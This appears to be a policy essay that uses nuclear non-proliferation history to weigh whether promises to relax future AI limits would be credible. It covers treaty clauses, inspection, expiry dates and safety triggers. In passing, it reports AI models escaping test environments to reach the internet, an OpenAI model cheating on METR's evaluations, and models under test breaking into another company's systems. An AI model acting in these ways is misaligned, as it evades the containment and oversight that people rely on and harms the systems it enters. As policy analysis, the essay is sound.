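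Panda and LaRoche think the lack of a shared disaster will make AI harder to govern. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned fear into political action. AI models from four leading companies have left their test environments and reached the internet without permission, but these incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused large-scale damage. A public that feels no danger is unlikely to punish a government for dropping a promise of restraint. But Hiroshima did not make the nuclear powers' promises reliable. They accepted Article VI 23 years later, and fear of nuclear attack was one of their reasons for keeping their own weapons. After an AI disaster, incumbents might be more willing to restrain themselves but much less willing to relax the limits on others.

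AI's value builds gradually, which makes some promises easier to keep. An old nuclear weapon still changes how other states treat its owner, so a nuclear power could not share last decade's bombs and feel safe. An AI incumbent might share last year's models and stay ahead. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, which they call an ambiguous and unproven concept, could one day give its creator a lasting advantage. The incumbent's choice would then be more like the one the nuclear powers faced, and it would have far more to lose by letting others catch up.

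Hatz reports a general reply to such objections: they overlook what people use the analogy for. Copying the IAEA's inspections would require AI to have something like uranium that inspectors can count, but doubting a deferred promise requires only a stronger party that will later gain by breaking its word and that nobody can compel to keep it. The differences between AI and nuclear weapons can change how much that party would gain and how heavily it would be penalized, but they do not remove the commitment problem.

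### Open models and the value of a lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months. If that is right, the incumbents have much less to withhold than the nuclear powers had in 1968, when other governments had no comparable way to get a warhead.

Horowitz and Kahn think open models could undermine the whole idea of AI non-proliferation. If open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have little reason to stockpile controlled chips, and there will be no small group of companies whose products a cartel could control. Open models also reduce the harm a latecomer suffers from a broken promise, because they give it a substitute that the incumbent cannot recall.

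The length of a lead in months does not show its value, however. A government that had a model like Mythos Preview four months before its rivals could search their networks for unknown flaws while the rivals were defenceless. A downloaded model also needs chips to run on, and countries outside the United States and China have too few to offer a model to a whole population as cheaply as the leaders can.

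The gap also depends on developers continuing to publish their models. An effective agreement to limit frontier AI would almost certainly have to ban publishing frontier models, because states that refused to sign could download them. Latecomers that signed would therefore lose this substitute, and might also lose the choice between American and Chinese suppliers.

Commercial value also affects how incumbents behave. A nuclear arsenal earns no money, whereas AI companies want to sell, and Gibbons describes a business model that relies on rapid and wide distribution. An incumbent would usually lose money by breaking a promise to let latecomers buy the use of finished models, so such a promise is fairly believable. The prospect of losing money did not stop the suspension of Fable 5, but the lost business may help to explain why the suspension was short.

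A company that sells access to AI loses money if a customer learns to build a competing model. Commercial interest therefore makes incumbents more willing to sell the use of AI but less willing to share the means of making it. A promise to lift limits on latecomers concerns the means of making AI, so incumbents have a commercial motive to break it, which the nuclear powers did not have.

### Giving up weapons and letting others in

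Article VI is meant to lead the nuclear powers to give up their own weapons. A promise to relax AI limits would instead let others have what the leading AI powers already have, while the leaders kept all of it. The NPT contains no such promise about weapons, since a non-nuclear state never gains the right to a bomb, however long it complies. The closer precedent is Article IV, under which states with peaceful nuclear technology undertook to help others obtain it. These pairings of AI promises with nuclear precedents are inferences.

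| Promise to latecomers | What the incumbent must do | Closest nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the limits on them | Let others build what it has already built | Article IV, and the export rules that suppliers later added |
| Share benefits | Supply technology, training or income | Article IV, especially the IAEA's aid programme |
| Restrain itself | Give up some of its own capability or speed | Article VI |

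Lifting the limits still resembles disarmament in one important way, since both shrink the stronger party's lead. But a nuclear power has to worry that a rival has hidden warheads, and it can always say it is waiting for the rival to disarm first. An incumbent can let a latecomer buy chips without anyone else acting first. Its main worry is that the latecomer will misuse them, which is a reasonable fear but also a possible excuse for keeping the limits.

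Latecomers could also detect a breach of an AI bargain more easily. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) complain that writers on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian material inside a state stays civilian, while arms-control agreements let states check each other's weapons. Both kinds are difficult, and Panda and McKeon think politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology. A state promised chips needs neither kind to find out whether they arrived. A breach that is easier to see is easier to punish, so the penalty for breaking a promise of access should be larger than the penalty for neglecting Article VI.

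### What Article IV delivered

Stauffacher warned that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear powers under-delivered on Article IV. Their record on it is better than their record on Article VI, though uneven.

The most regular help comes from the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and advice to more than 140 countries and territories. Most of this help has little to do with electricity. The agency helps hospitals treat cancer with radiation, plant breeders develop hardier crops and water authorities trace underground supplies. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar eradicate the tsetse fly, which carries a disease that kills cattle, by releasing large numbers of sterilised males.

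The usual complaint is about money. IAEA members pay for safeguards through compulsory contributions, but they pay for most technical cooperation through a voluntary fund. Developing countries have objected for decades that the help they receive under the bargain lacks the secure funding that the restrictions on them have. The technical cooperation programme is also open to IAEA members outside the NPT, and Pakistan has long received help through it, so it is not really a reward for giving up the bomb.

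Nuclear power has spread less than people hoped in 1968. Horowitz and Kahn note that it supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and Africa has one nuclear power station, at Koeberg in South Africa. Suppliers' refusals explain only part of this, since reactors are also very expensive and many poorer countries have electricity grids too small for a large one. The peaceful nuclear explosions promised in Article V were never provided, because engineers and governments lost interest in them. A latecomer should therefore consider both whether a promised benefit will arrive and whether it will still be worth having.

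South Korea shows what the bargain could achieve. It began by buying foreign reactors, learned to build its own, and developed a large industry that competed with the companies that had taught it. In 2009 it won a contract to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. But the United States, its main supplier, kept control over the stages closest to a bomb. For decades it withheld the consent that South Korea needed to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from American-supplied fuel, and it declared support for a process leading to both only in late 2025.

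### The suppliers tighten the rules

Suppliers drew that line gradually, and mostly after other states had joined the treaty. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters began to meet in London the next year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In guidelines published in 1978, they agreed to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme, they agreed to stop selling reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states without safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In 2011 they tightened the conditions for exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology.

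The states that wanted to buy nuclear technology had no vote on these restrictions. Non-aligned governments have often complained that a group outside the treaty was restricting a right the treaty gave them. The suppliers can answer that Article IV protects only peaceful uses that conform with Articles I and II, that it does not entitle anyone to a particular plant, and that India had shown that a reactor supplied for peaceful use could help make a bomb. Each tightening followed a real failure, but from the buyers' point of view, the suppliers had changed the terms after the buyers had given up the bomb.

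The power station at Tarapur in India shows that even a detailed contract could fail. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply its fuel for 30 years. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion, Congress passed a law in 1978 that barred nuclear exports to countries without safeguards on all their facilities, and American deliveries ended in the early 1980s. France took over the supply. The cutoff did not breach Article IV of the NPT, because India was outside the treaty and had given Washington good cause. But the case shows that a legislature can override a long-term commitment and that a buyer benefits from having a second supplier.

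In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 rule. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary halt to testing, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. The United States pressed for the exemption, partly because it wanted India as a counterweight to China. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last members to give way.

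Supporters of the exemption argued that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection and gave India a stake in the rules. Opponents replied that India had refused to give up the bomb and now enjoyed the trade that other states had received for giving it up. Pakistan asked Washington for similar treatment and did not get it, which suggests that India's importance to the United States mattered more than any general standard of good behaviour.

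The exemption for India is the nearest the nuclear powers have come to relaxing limits on a latecomer, and India had never accepted those limits. An AI latecomer might conclude that it should stay outside an agreement and make itself too important to exclude. But staying outside also hurt India, which waited 34 years after its first explosion for the exemption and ran its reactors on too little uranium for part of that time. Afterward, India could buy foreign uranium, but no American company built a reactor there in the next fifteen years, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

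### When help makes proliferation easier

Suppliers had some evidence for their caution. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found that countries receiving IAEA aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to engage in nuclear weapons programmes. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel, and some stages produce skills and material that a weapons programme also needs. The finding does not justify refusing aid unrelated to the fuel cycle, such as a radiotherapy machine for a hospital.

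It is also hard to tell how much aid creates a government's ambition to build a bomb, because a government that already wants one has a strong reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that such a programme makes building a bomb technically easier but politically harder, because it attracts attention and gives foreign suppliers something to take away. The two studies measure different things, and both could be right if the kind of help matters more than the amount.

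For AI, this suggests that incumbents should find it easiest to share what is furthest from building a frontier model, such as training for doctors and civil servants, subsidised use of finished models and help with local languages. Latecomers can reasonably expect to get much of this, though perhaps with less money than promised. They have more reason to doubt a promise that they will later be allowed to train frontier models themselves. The nuclear suppliers guarded the equivalent stages of nuclear technology most closely, partly because of real danger, and they relaxed their rules for a state they wanted as a partner.

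The critics' point about general usefulness is a problem for this comparison too. A nuclear supplier can send a hospital a radiation source without sending an enrichment plant. An AI model that reads medical scans or checks a bank's software may have much the same abilities as one that finds ways to break into that software. Panda and LaRoche write, in the sentence Gibbons quotes, that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to publicly releasing a capability that anyone can use and improve. Incumbents could therefore cite safety to refuse almost any request, and a latecomer would struggle to tell a genuine concern from a commercial one. A developer can limit the danger by keeping the model on its own computers and blocking particular uses, but the latecomer would then be exposed to another order like the one of June 2026.

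## Terms that could make a later relaxation of AI limits credible

A latecomer could more easily accept the risk of another order like the one in June 2026 if its agreement with the incumbents left them less room to change their minds. Article VI left the nuclear powers plenty of room, and some critics think this is why they have done so little to disarm. If they are right, better drafting could make an AI incumbent's promise more credible.

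### Dates, numbers and inspectors

Pugwash, an international network of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, published a set of briefs called *The NPT at a Crossroads* in 2026. In it, Cesar Jaramillo argues that the nuclear powers have turned Article VI from a legal obligation into "a matter of political discretion" by resisting the timelines, verification and benchmarks that would let anyone hold them to it. Without measures of progress, he writes, "good faith cannot be distinguished from repetition".

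Other promises by the same governments support his argument. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres by June 1991, and they scrapped almost 2,700 missiles by the deadline. Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recall that thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The United States and Russia also met New START's limits by the agreed date. The two largest nuclear powers kept these promises, which others could check by counting weapons, but did much less to meet their obligations under Article VI.

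Exact terms may not be why governments keep some promises, because governments tend to accept exact terms for things they have already decided to do. The United States objected to the words "all speed" in 1967, which suggests that Article VI was vague partly because of reluctance. Exact terms have also failed when governments were unwilling. In 2000 the parties called for a fissile-material treaty within five years, but the negotiations never got going. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was precise, but the United States lawfully withdrew from it once it wanted missile defences.

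A clause can make a breach easier to see, more heavily penalized or less rewarding, though it cannot make an incumbent want to keep a promise. In the two-part model, a latecomer signs if its immediate gain from others' restraint (*S*) plus the expected value of the promise (*pB*) is at least as large as what it gives up (*C*). An incumbent keeps its word if the expected penalty (*dL*) is at least as large as its gain from breaking it (*G*). Drafters can change these terms in several ways.

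### One limit for everyone

The simplest term is a limit that binds the incumbents too. Sundeep Waslekar, who heads a think tank called the Strategic Foresight Group, urges India in his mid-2025 essay *India's AI Gambit* to rally developing countries behind an "AI of Humanity Agreement". He likens it to an "inverse" NPT. The NPT gave privileges to five states, whereas his agreement would hold everyone to 10²⁸ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²¹ for running one. He expects this to constrain only a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese. The training cap is 100,000 times what India's language models used at the time, so Indian developers would run short of money, chips and electricity long before reaching it. Waslekar also wants a jointly governed research laboratory, similar to the ITER fusion project, and training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa.

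A common cap raises *S*, because the latecomer gains from the incumbents' restraint as well as its neighbours'. In the earlier example, a latecomer that saw a 0.2 chance of the promise being kept valued the whole offer at 6.4, less than the 10 it would lose by signing. If the incumbents' restraint raises *S* from 4 to 8, the offer is worth 10.4 and the latecomer signs, although it trusts the incumbents no more than before. The cap may also slow the growth of *G*, since an incumbent that cannot train larger models finds it harder to extend its lead.

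But AI systems can become more capable even under a cap on computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for the ten years of Waslekar's cap, a developer could do with 10²⁸ operations what would have taken almost 60,000 times as many at the start. The leading companies would probably gain most from these improvements because they employ many of the best researchers. They might also have given up nothing at signing, since Waslekar set his cap well above what he expected OpenAI's GPT-5 to need.

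The draft treaty addresses both problems by restricting research into better training methods and setting its cap at 10²⁴ operations, a ten-thousandth of Waslekar's. Even this common cap would favour the leaders. Some models had already passed it by 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the draft allows continued use of existing AI. Waslekar puts India's models at around 10²³. India could therefore grow about tenfold, with the coalition approving and monitoring each large training run, but would then have to stop at a level the leaders had already passed. This resembles the NPT's 1967 cutoff date, though the comparison is an inference.

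The table compares the two proposals with the NPT.

| | NPT | Waslekar's agreement | Draft on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the main limit binds | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Everyone | Everyone, but existing models stay in use |
| Duration | 25 years, then indefinite | Ten years at first | Unlimited |
| Reviews | Every five years | Every five years | Every three years |
| Who can change the limits | A majority of parties that includes all five nuclear-weapon states | Not specified | The United States and China, by consensus |
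| Checks on the strongest | None required | "Rigorous audit protocols" | Monitoring of large chip clusters; inspections on suspicion if both powers agree |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Not specified | Twelve months' notice and surrender of large chip clusters |

### Limits that lapse unless renewed

An incumbent keeps its advantage under an undated promise by doing nothing. With an expiry date, the limits end unless the latecomers agree to renew them, so the incumbent has to offer something for their agreement. The non-nuclear states had a weak form of this power until they gave it up in 1995. In the model, an expiry date raises *p* because relaxation no longer depends on the incumbent acting.

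Waslekar's ten-year term could work this way, but he does not explain what would happen if the parties disagreed in the tenth year. The draft on superintelligence has no expiry date. It invites all parties to its review conferences, but only its Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can amend it. Other states may recommend changes, but the Council need not adopt them. Only emergency changes to the limits can expire. The head of the treaty's technical body can make these at once, but they lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them.

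Incumbents could press or reward individual latecomers to win a renewal vote, but this would be harder if renewal required a separate majority among the latecomers. Incumbents could also let the treaty lapse and then use their own export laws to block chip sales. Suppose a latecomer is 90 per cent sure that the limits will end. If it can then buy what it needs, *B* is 12 and the whole offer is worth 14.8. If suppliers still refuse to sell, the freedom to build might be worth only 5, so the offer is worth 8.5 and the latecomer should not sign. An expiry clause is therefore worth much more to a latecomer if the agreement also commits suppliers to sell.

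A serious objection to automatic lapse is that the danger may outlast the treaty. New START's limits ended on 5 February 2026 because the treaty expired, though neither arsenal had become any safer. The consequences could be far worse if limits lapsed on AI that might escape human control. The superintelligence draft is meant to halt such AI for as long as necessary, potentially decades, and its notes describe the text's resistance to "short-term pressures to relax thresholds" as a strength.

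Drafters could meet the objection by making the incumbents' advantages expire instead of the limits. If the latecomers did not renew the arrangement, the incumbents would have to retire models above the common cap or open their data centres to the latecomers' inspectors. The limits would remain in force, and the incumbents would be the ones who needed renewal. Neither proposal contains such a clause, and incumbents would probably resist it more than any other because it threatens what they already own.

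### A safety finding as the trigger

A fixed date may arrive before the danger has passed, so a drafter might tie relaxation to evidence instead. Finke calls this a relaxation condition, and found no precedent for one in the agreements he reviewed. The superintelligence draft suggests several in its explanatory text, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. None of these conditions appears in the treaty's articles, so the Council could keep the limits even after deciding that all of them had been met, or lift the limits when none had been.

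The explanatory text adds that world leaders might also want progress on unemployment, concentrated power and "geopolitical destabilization". Geopolitical tension never ends completely, so an incumbent could always cite it, much as defenders of the nuclear powers cite the NPT preamble's words about "the easing of international tension". This parallel is also an inference.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to cut its enrichment capacity and uranium stock, and other states agreed to lift sanctions once the IAEA confirmed the cuts. The IAEA's confirmation was the trigger, and the main nuclear sanctions ended the day it came, in January 2016. The trigger worked because inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and because the IAEA belonged to neither side. But it determined only when sanctions would be lifted and did not prevent their return. *Governing dual-use technologies*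 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States withdrew in 2018, while IAEA reports still showed Iran complying, and then restored its sanctions. The Trump administration complained that the deal did not restrict Iran's nuclear programme enough and did not cover its missiles or its role in regional conflicts.

AI safety is much harder to measure than uranium. In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that one OpenAI model cheated so much on its tests that METR could not reliably measure its capabilities. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) treats the episode as an early warning, since OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems the next month. A trigger for relaxing limits that depends on test results would be of little use if the system being tested can distort them. Only the incumbents would have the most advanced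 models, so they would also control much of the evidence.

Researchers have begun to study triggers in existing treaties. In arms control, a trigger is usually an event that sets off a duty, such as admitting inspectors. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University held a research event on what arms control could teach AI governance. For that event, Josephine Schwab compared the triggers in nuclear agreements with those in chemical and biological ones, to see whether the nuclear design is distinctive and could transfer to AI. She kept only agreements since 1963 that the United States, Russia or China had joined, because the same powers would dominate an AI treaty. That choice makes sense, but the sample cannot show which triggers the great powers refused to accept, and it leaves out environmental treaties, where parties have adjusted limits to scientific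 findings. Another analysis from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) scored 31 agreements on how intensively they verify compliance, using six variables that include how automatically a trigger works and how deep the inspectors' access goes. An AI treaty could do well on the first and badly on the second, for instance if every large training run set off an inspection but the inspectors could see very little.

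Who certifies that the conditions have been met may matter more than the test itself. The US government judged for itself when to lift its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, a New York Times report in Deccan Herald, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it had taken steps to address the risks. He reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. A government may reasonably want that freedom in an emergency, but a latecomer promised relaxation on such terms would have to trust the party that gains from delay.

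With a trigger, *p* in the model is the chance that the finding is made multiplied by the chance that the incumbent then acts on it. If a latecomer puts these at 0.6 and 0.8, *p* is 0.48. The promise is then worth 5.76 and the whole offer 9.76, just short of the 10 the latecomer needs. An impartial certifier raises the second chance, but it cannot raise the first if AI turns out to be dangerous for decades. A latecomer that accepts a safety trigger has to accept that risk.

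### Benefits paid at once or held by others

An incumbent can also provide some benefits at signing, which add to *S* without requiring the latecomer to trust it. But chips and models go out of date, so a single transfer loses most of its value within a few years, and the latecomer is soon waiting for the next one. The latecomer is also exposed if the supplier can recall the benefits, as O'Keefe proposes.

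A third party could protect both sides by holding the goods on terms that neither can change alone. Since 2019, for example, the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to load one large reactor. A member state whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons can buy from the reserve if it meets the agency's conditions. Because the agency owns the uranium, the buyer does not need its former supplier to resume sales.

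An AI version might hold model weights and chips in a neutral country. The notes to the superintelligence draft describe three technical measures that would help: the United States and China could install switches that let either permanently shut off the other's chip clusters, chips could need regular approval from several parties to keep working, or states could place important equipment in third countries that could seize it. In the notes, these measures are meant to deter states from withdrawing and building forbidden systems. The same measures could also secure promises to latecomers, for example if latecomers held one of the keys that an incumbent's chips needed. That use is an inference, and it would be a very large concession. In the model it lowers *G*, the incumbent's gain from breaking its promise, because breaking it would disable part of the incumbent's own equipment. If the expected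 penalty is 6, an incumbent breaks its promise when it would gain 8 but keeps it when it would gain only 5.

Incumbents could still fill the reserve with outdated models and withhold the updates. Uranium keeps its value for decades, but model weights soon lose theirs without updates. The host's location matters too, since the US order of June 2026 reached Anthropic's users everywhere because the company is American. A neutral body that ran American chips and models would need a binding promise that Washington would not cut off its supplies, and the latecomer would again have to decide whether to believe a promise.

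Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest that mid-sized economies form a partnership to build their own models. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, access to Mythos 5, and ten days later the American order ended that access. Members of a partnership would own the models and have a say in how they are trained. The plan's proponents admit that it has limits. Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and nobody has yet shown that the newest methods of spreading one training run across several sites work at the largest scale. A strict global cap might also forbid the partnership's most useful models. Even so, a latecomer that could plausibly join such a partnership is a more valuable partner and a more troublesome opponent, which raises *L* for an incumbent that breaks its promise to it.

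### Inspecting the incumbents

Inspection raises *d*, the chance that other states punish a breach, only to the extent that those states are willing to act on the findings. Suppose inspectors would catch a breach 90 per cent of the time and other states would punish a detected breach 40 per cent of the time. Then *d* is 0.36, and if the penalty *L* is 20, the expected penalty is 7.2. An incumbent that gains 8 by cheating will cheat even though inspectors would probably catch it. Drafters therefore gain little by improving detection without also making punishment more likely.

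The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Where checks exist, the parties often carry them out themselves. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements and found that in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms the two sides inspected each other. Institutions such as treaty bodies ran only about a fifth of all mechanisms, but they carried out nine of the thirteen challenge inspections, which follow a suspected violation.

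Washington let Soviet inspectors into Utah because Moscow let Americans into Votkinsk. A latecomer without a frontier data centre cannot offer the same trade, so it needs an institution that can inspect stronger states on its behalf. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments start by overseeing their own AI laboratories while states prepare an international inspectorate. A latecomer would gain little from the first stage, since it would have to trust the incumbent's government to report on the incumbent's companies.

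The superintelligence draft includes parts of such an institution. Any party may request a challenge inspection, and the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China can each veto an inspection of itself. The technical body must share all its information with those two governments, but other parties have no right to it. This arrangement suits two rivals that mainly fear each other but gives a latecomer no way to check either of them.

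Joel Christoph, who worked on *Who Watches?*, proposes lighter measures for the nuclear powers in the Pugwash collection, drawing on ideas from AI governance. Willing nuclear-weapon states would use a common form to publish ranges for their deployed warheads, their fissile material outside weapons and their spending on modernisation, and would answer other parties' questions within a fixed time. He also proposes a fund to help non-nuclear states take part in treaty meetings, and statements every two years on the use of AI in nuclear command systems. Christoph does not apply these measures to AI, but the first would have incumbents report their largest training runs and their refusals to sell chips, and answer latecomers' questions by a deadline.

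Incumbents might agree to such reports because they require little, but a state can easily stop making them, as Britain and France showed when they ceased publishing the size of their arsenals. Christoph hopes that over time a state's silence will become informative. That would help a latecomer decide whether to trust a state's next promise, but not help enforce promises already made.

### A right to stop complying

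A latecomer also needs a way to respond when an incumbent defaults. Sweden tried and failed to write something like this into the NPT. General treaty law already allows a state, under some conditions, to suspend its duties towards another that has seriously breached a treaty, but the two usually disagree about whether there was a breach. A clause could settle in advance what counts as one. For instance, if the agreed chips had not arrived by a certain date, the latecomer's limits would be suspended until they did. The incumbent would then lose the latecomer's restraint as well as its goodwill, which raises *L*.

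The superintelligence draft takes the opposite approach. A state that withdraws must give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. If it later works towards superintelligence, other states may sabotage or attack its facilities. The drafters fear that one state's exit could start a race, which is reasonable given what they believe about superintelligence. But the clause makes no exception for a state that leaves because the United States or China broke the rules. A member can complain about either country to the Executive Council, but the accused country would have a veto there.

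Iran had a written right of this kind. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stated that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments, in whole or in part. A year after the United States withdrew, Iran began to do so in steps. It did not recover its trade with the United States, and in June 2025 Israeli and American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites. Iran's leaders had made their own choices in the meantime, including enriching uranium far beyond what a power station needs. Still, a right to stop complying does not protect a state from later action by a stronger one.

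The form of an agreement also affects how easily the stronger side can leave. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) notes that negotiators made the Iran deal a political agreement so that it would not need the US Senate's approval. That made it easier to reach, but also easier for the next president to abandon. An incumbent that offers latecomers the same kind of pledge can also leave easily, even if every other clause is strict.

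### Chemical weapons and the ozone layer

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, shows how a promise with dates and measures works in practice. It bans the weapons for everyone and required states that had them to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous stocks within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and everything within ten. A state could ask for up to five more years. An international body inspects the destruction and investigates alleged violations, as Wasil and colleagues describe.

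The two largest possessors of chemical weapons missed the final deadline of April 2012. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than eleven years late. The American delay came mostly from technical trouble, cost, and opposition from people in Kentucky and Colorado who did not want the weapons burned near their homes. But the work continued under five presidents, and having missed the deadline, Washington had to keep reporting how much remained. The deadline made the delay visible and gave officials who wanted to finish a reason to keep funding the work.

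The case makes the device look somewhat more effective than it is, because the United States had decided by 1991 that it did not need chemical weapons even for retaliation, so *G* in the model was small. The convention did less where a government still valued the weapons. Syria joined in 2013, declared a stock for destruction and went on using chemical weapons.

Poorer countries wanted refrigerators, and the cheapest ones used the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted to protect the ozone layer. The protocol gave developing countries with low consumption of these chemicals ten extra years to comply. That did not satisfy China or India, which joined only after the parties created a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones. Rich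 countries had to stop producing the main ozone-destroying chemicals for their own use by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the stronger parties acted first, the reverse of the NPT's order, and the weaker ones could watch them do it before their own duties took full effect. The treaty also protected poorer countries if the promised money and technology did not arrive. It acknowledged that their ability to comply would depend on this support, and it let a country that had not received enough report this to the other parties and seek relief without leaving the treaty. While the parties considered the case, nobody could start proceedings against that country for missing its targets.

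The protocol also offers a model for certification. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years, and the parties can then adjust the schedule by a two-thirds vote that must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. They have sped up the phase-out several times this way. An AI agreement could use the same process to relax or tighten its limits, so that neither incumbents nor latecomers could act alone.

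The Montreal Protocol also succeeded because a few large companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals and found substitutes they could sell. The world could tolerate ten years of extra emissions from poorer countries because the damage built up slowly. An AI agreement on the same pattern would make the incumbents stop first and give latecomers more time to build. People who think a single dangerous system could be fatal would never accept that grace period. The pattern suits agreements on AI's slower harms, or on sharing income and access, much better than a ban on superintelligence.

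### Whether incumbents would accept such terms

One objection is that incumbents strong enough to dictate the terms will refuse any clause that binds them. The drafting of Article VI supports this, and so does the superintelligence draft, whose authors had no state to defend but still gave the two leading powers a veto over almost everything. Christoph concludes from nuclear history that the regimes that survive political stress "demand the least on the margin from parties in the worst mood". If he is right, a treaty with every provision a latecomer might want would either go unsigned or not last long.

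Incumbents have conceded terms when they needed other states. The superpowers accepted a limited first term for the NPT because Italy, West Germany and others balked at a permanent one. Rich countries agreed to pay for the ozone fund when two of the largest future producers of ozone-depleting chemicals were outside the treaty. Some states without frontier AI have something the leaders need. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, and the machines that print their finest patterns come from one Dutch company. Taiwan and the Netherlands could ask for inspection rights or a renewal vote and expect to be taken seriously. Kenya or Bolivia probably could not, unless larger states negotiated on their behalf. This leverage fades once the agreement is in force, so states without frontier AI should obtain their guarantees before they sign.

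The incumbents' fear of AI could make them more or less willing to offer other states concessions. A government that thought a breakout anywhere would be fatal should be willing to concede a great deal for every state's cooperation. The superintelligence draft mentions benefits that could encourage states to join, such as security and access to AI infrastructure. But it mainly predicts that a coalition led by Washington and Beijing would have enough influence to attract nearly every country and could suppress AI development in the rest. A coalition that believes this has little reason to offer anyone a renewal vote. Coe and Vaynman's account of the NPT suggests that such a coalition would be overconfident, because coercing a few states was practical for the superpowers only while most complied willingly.
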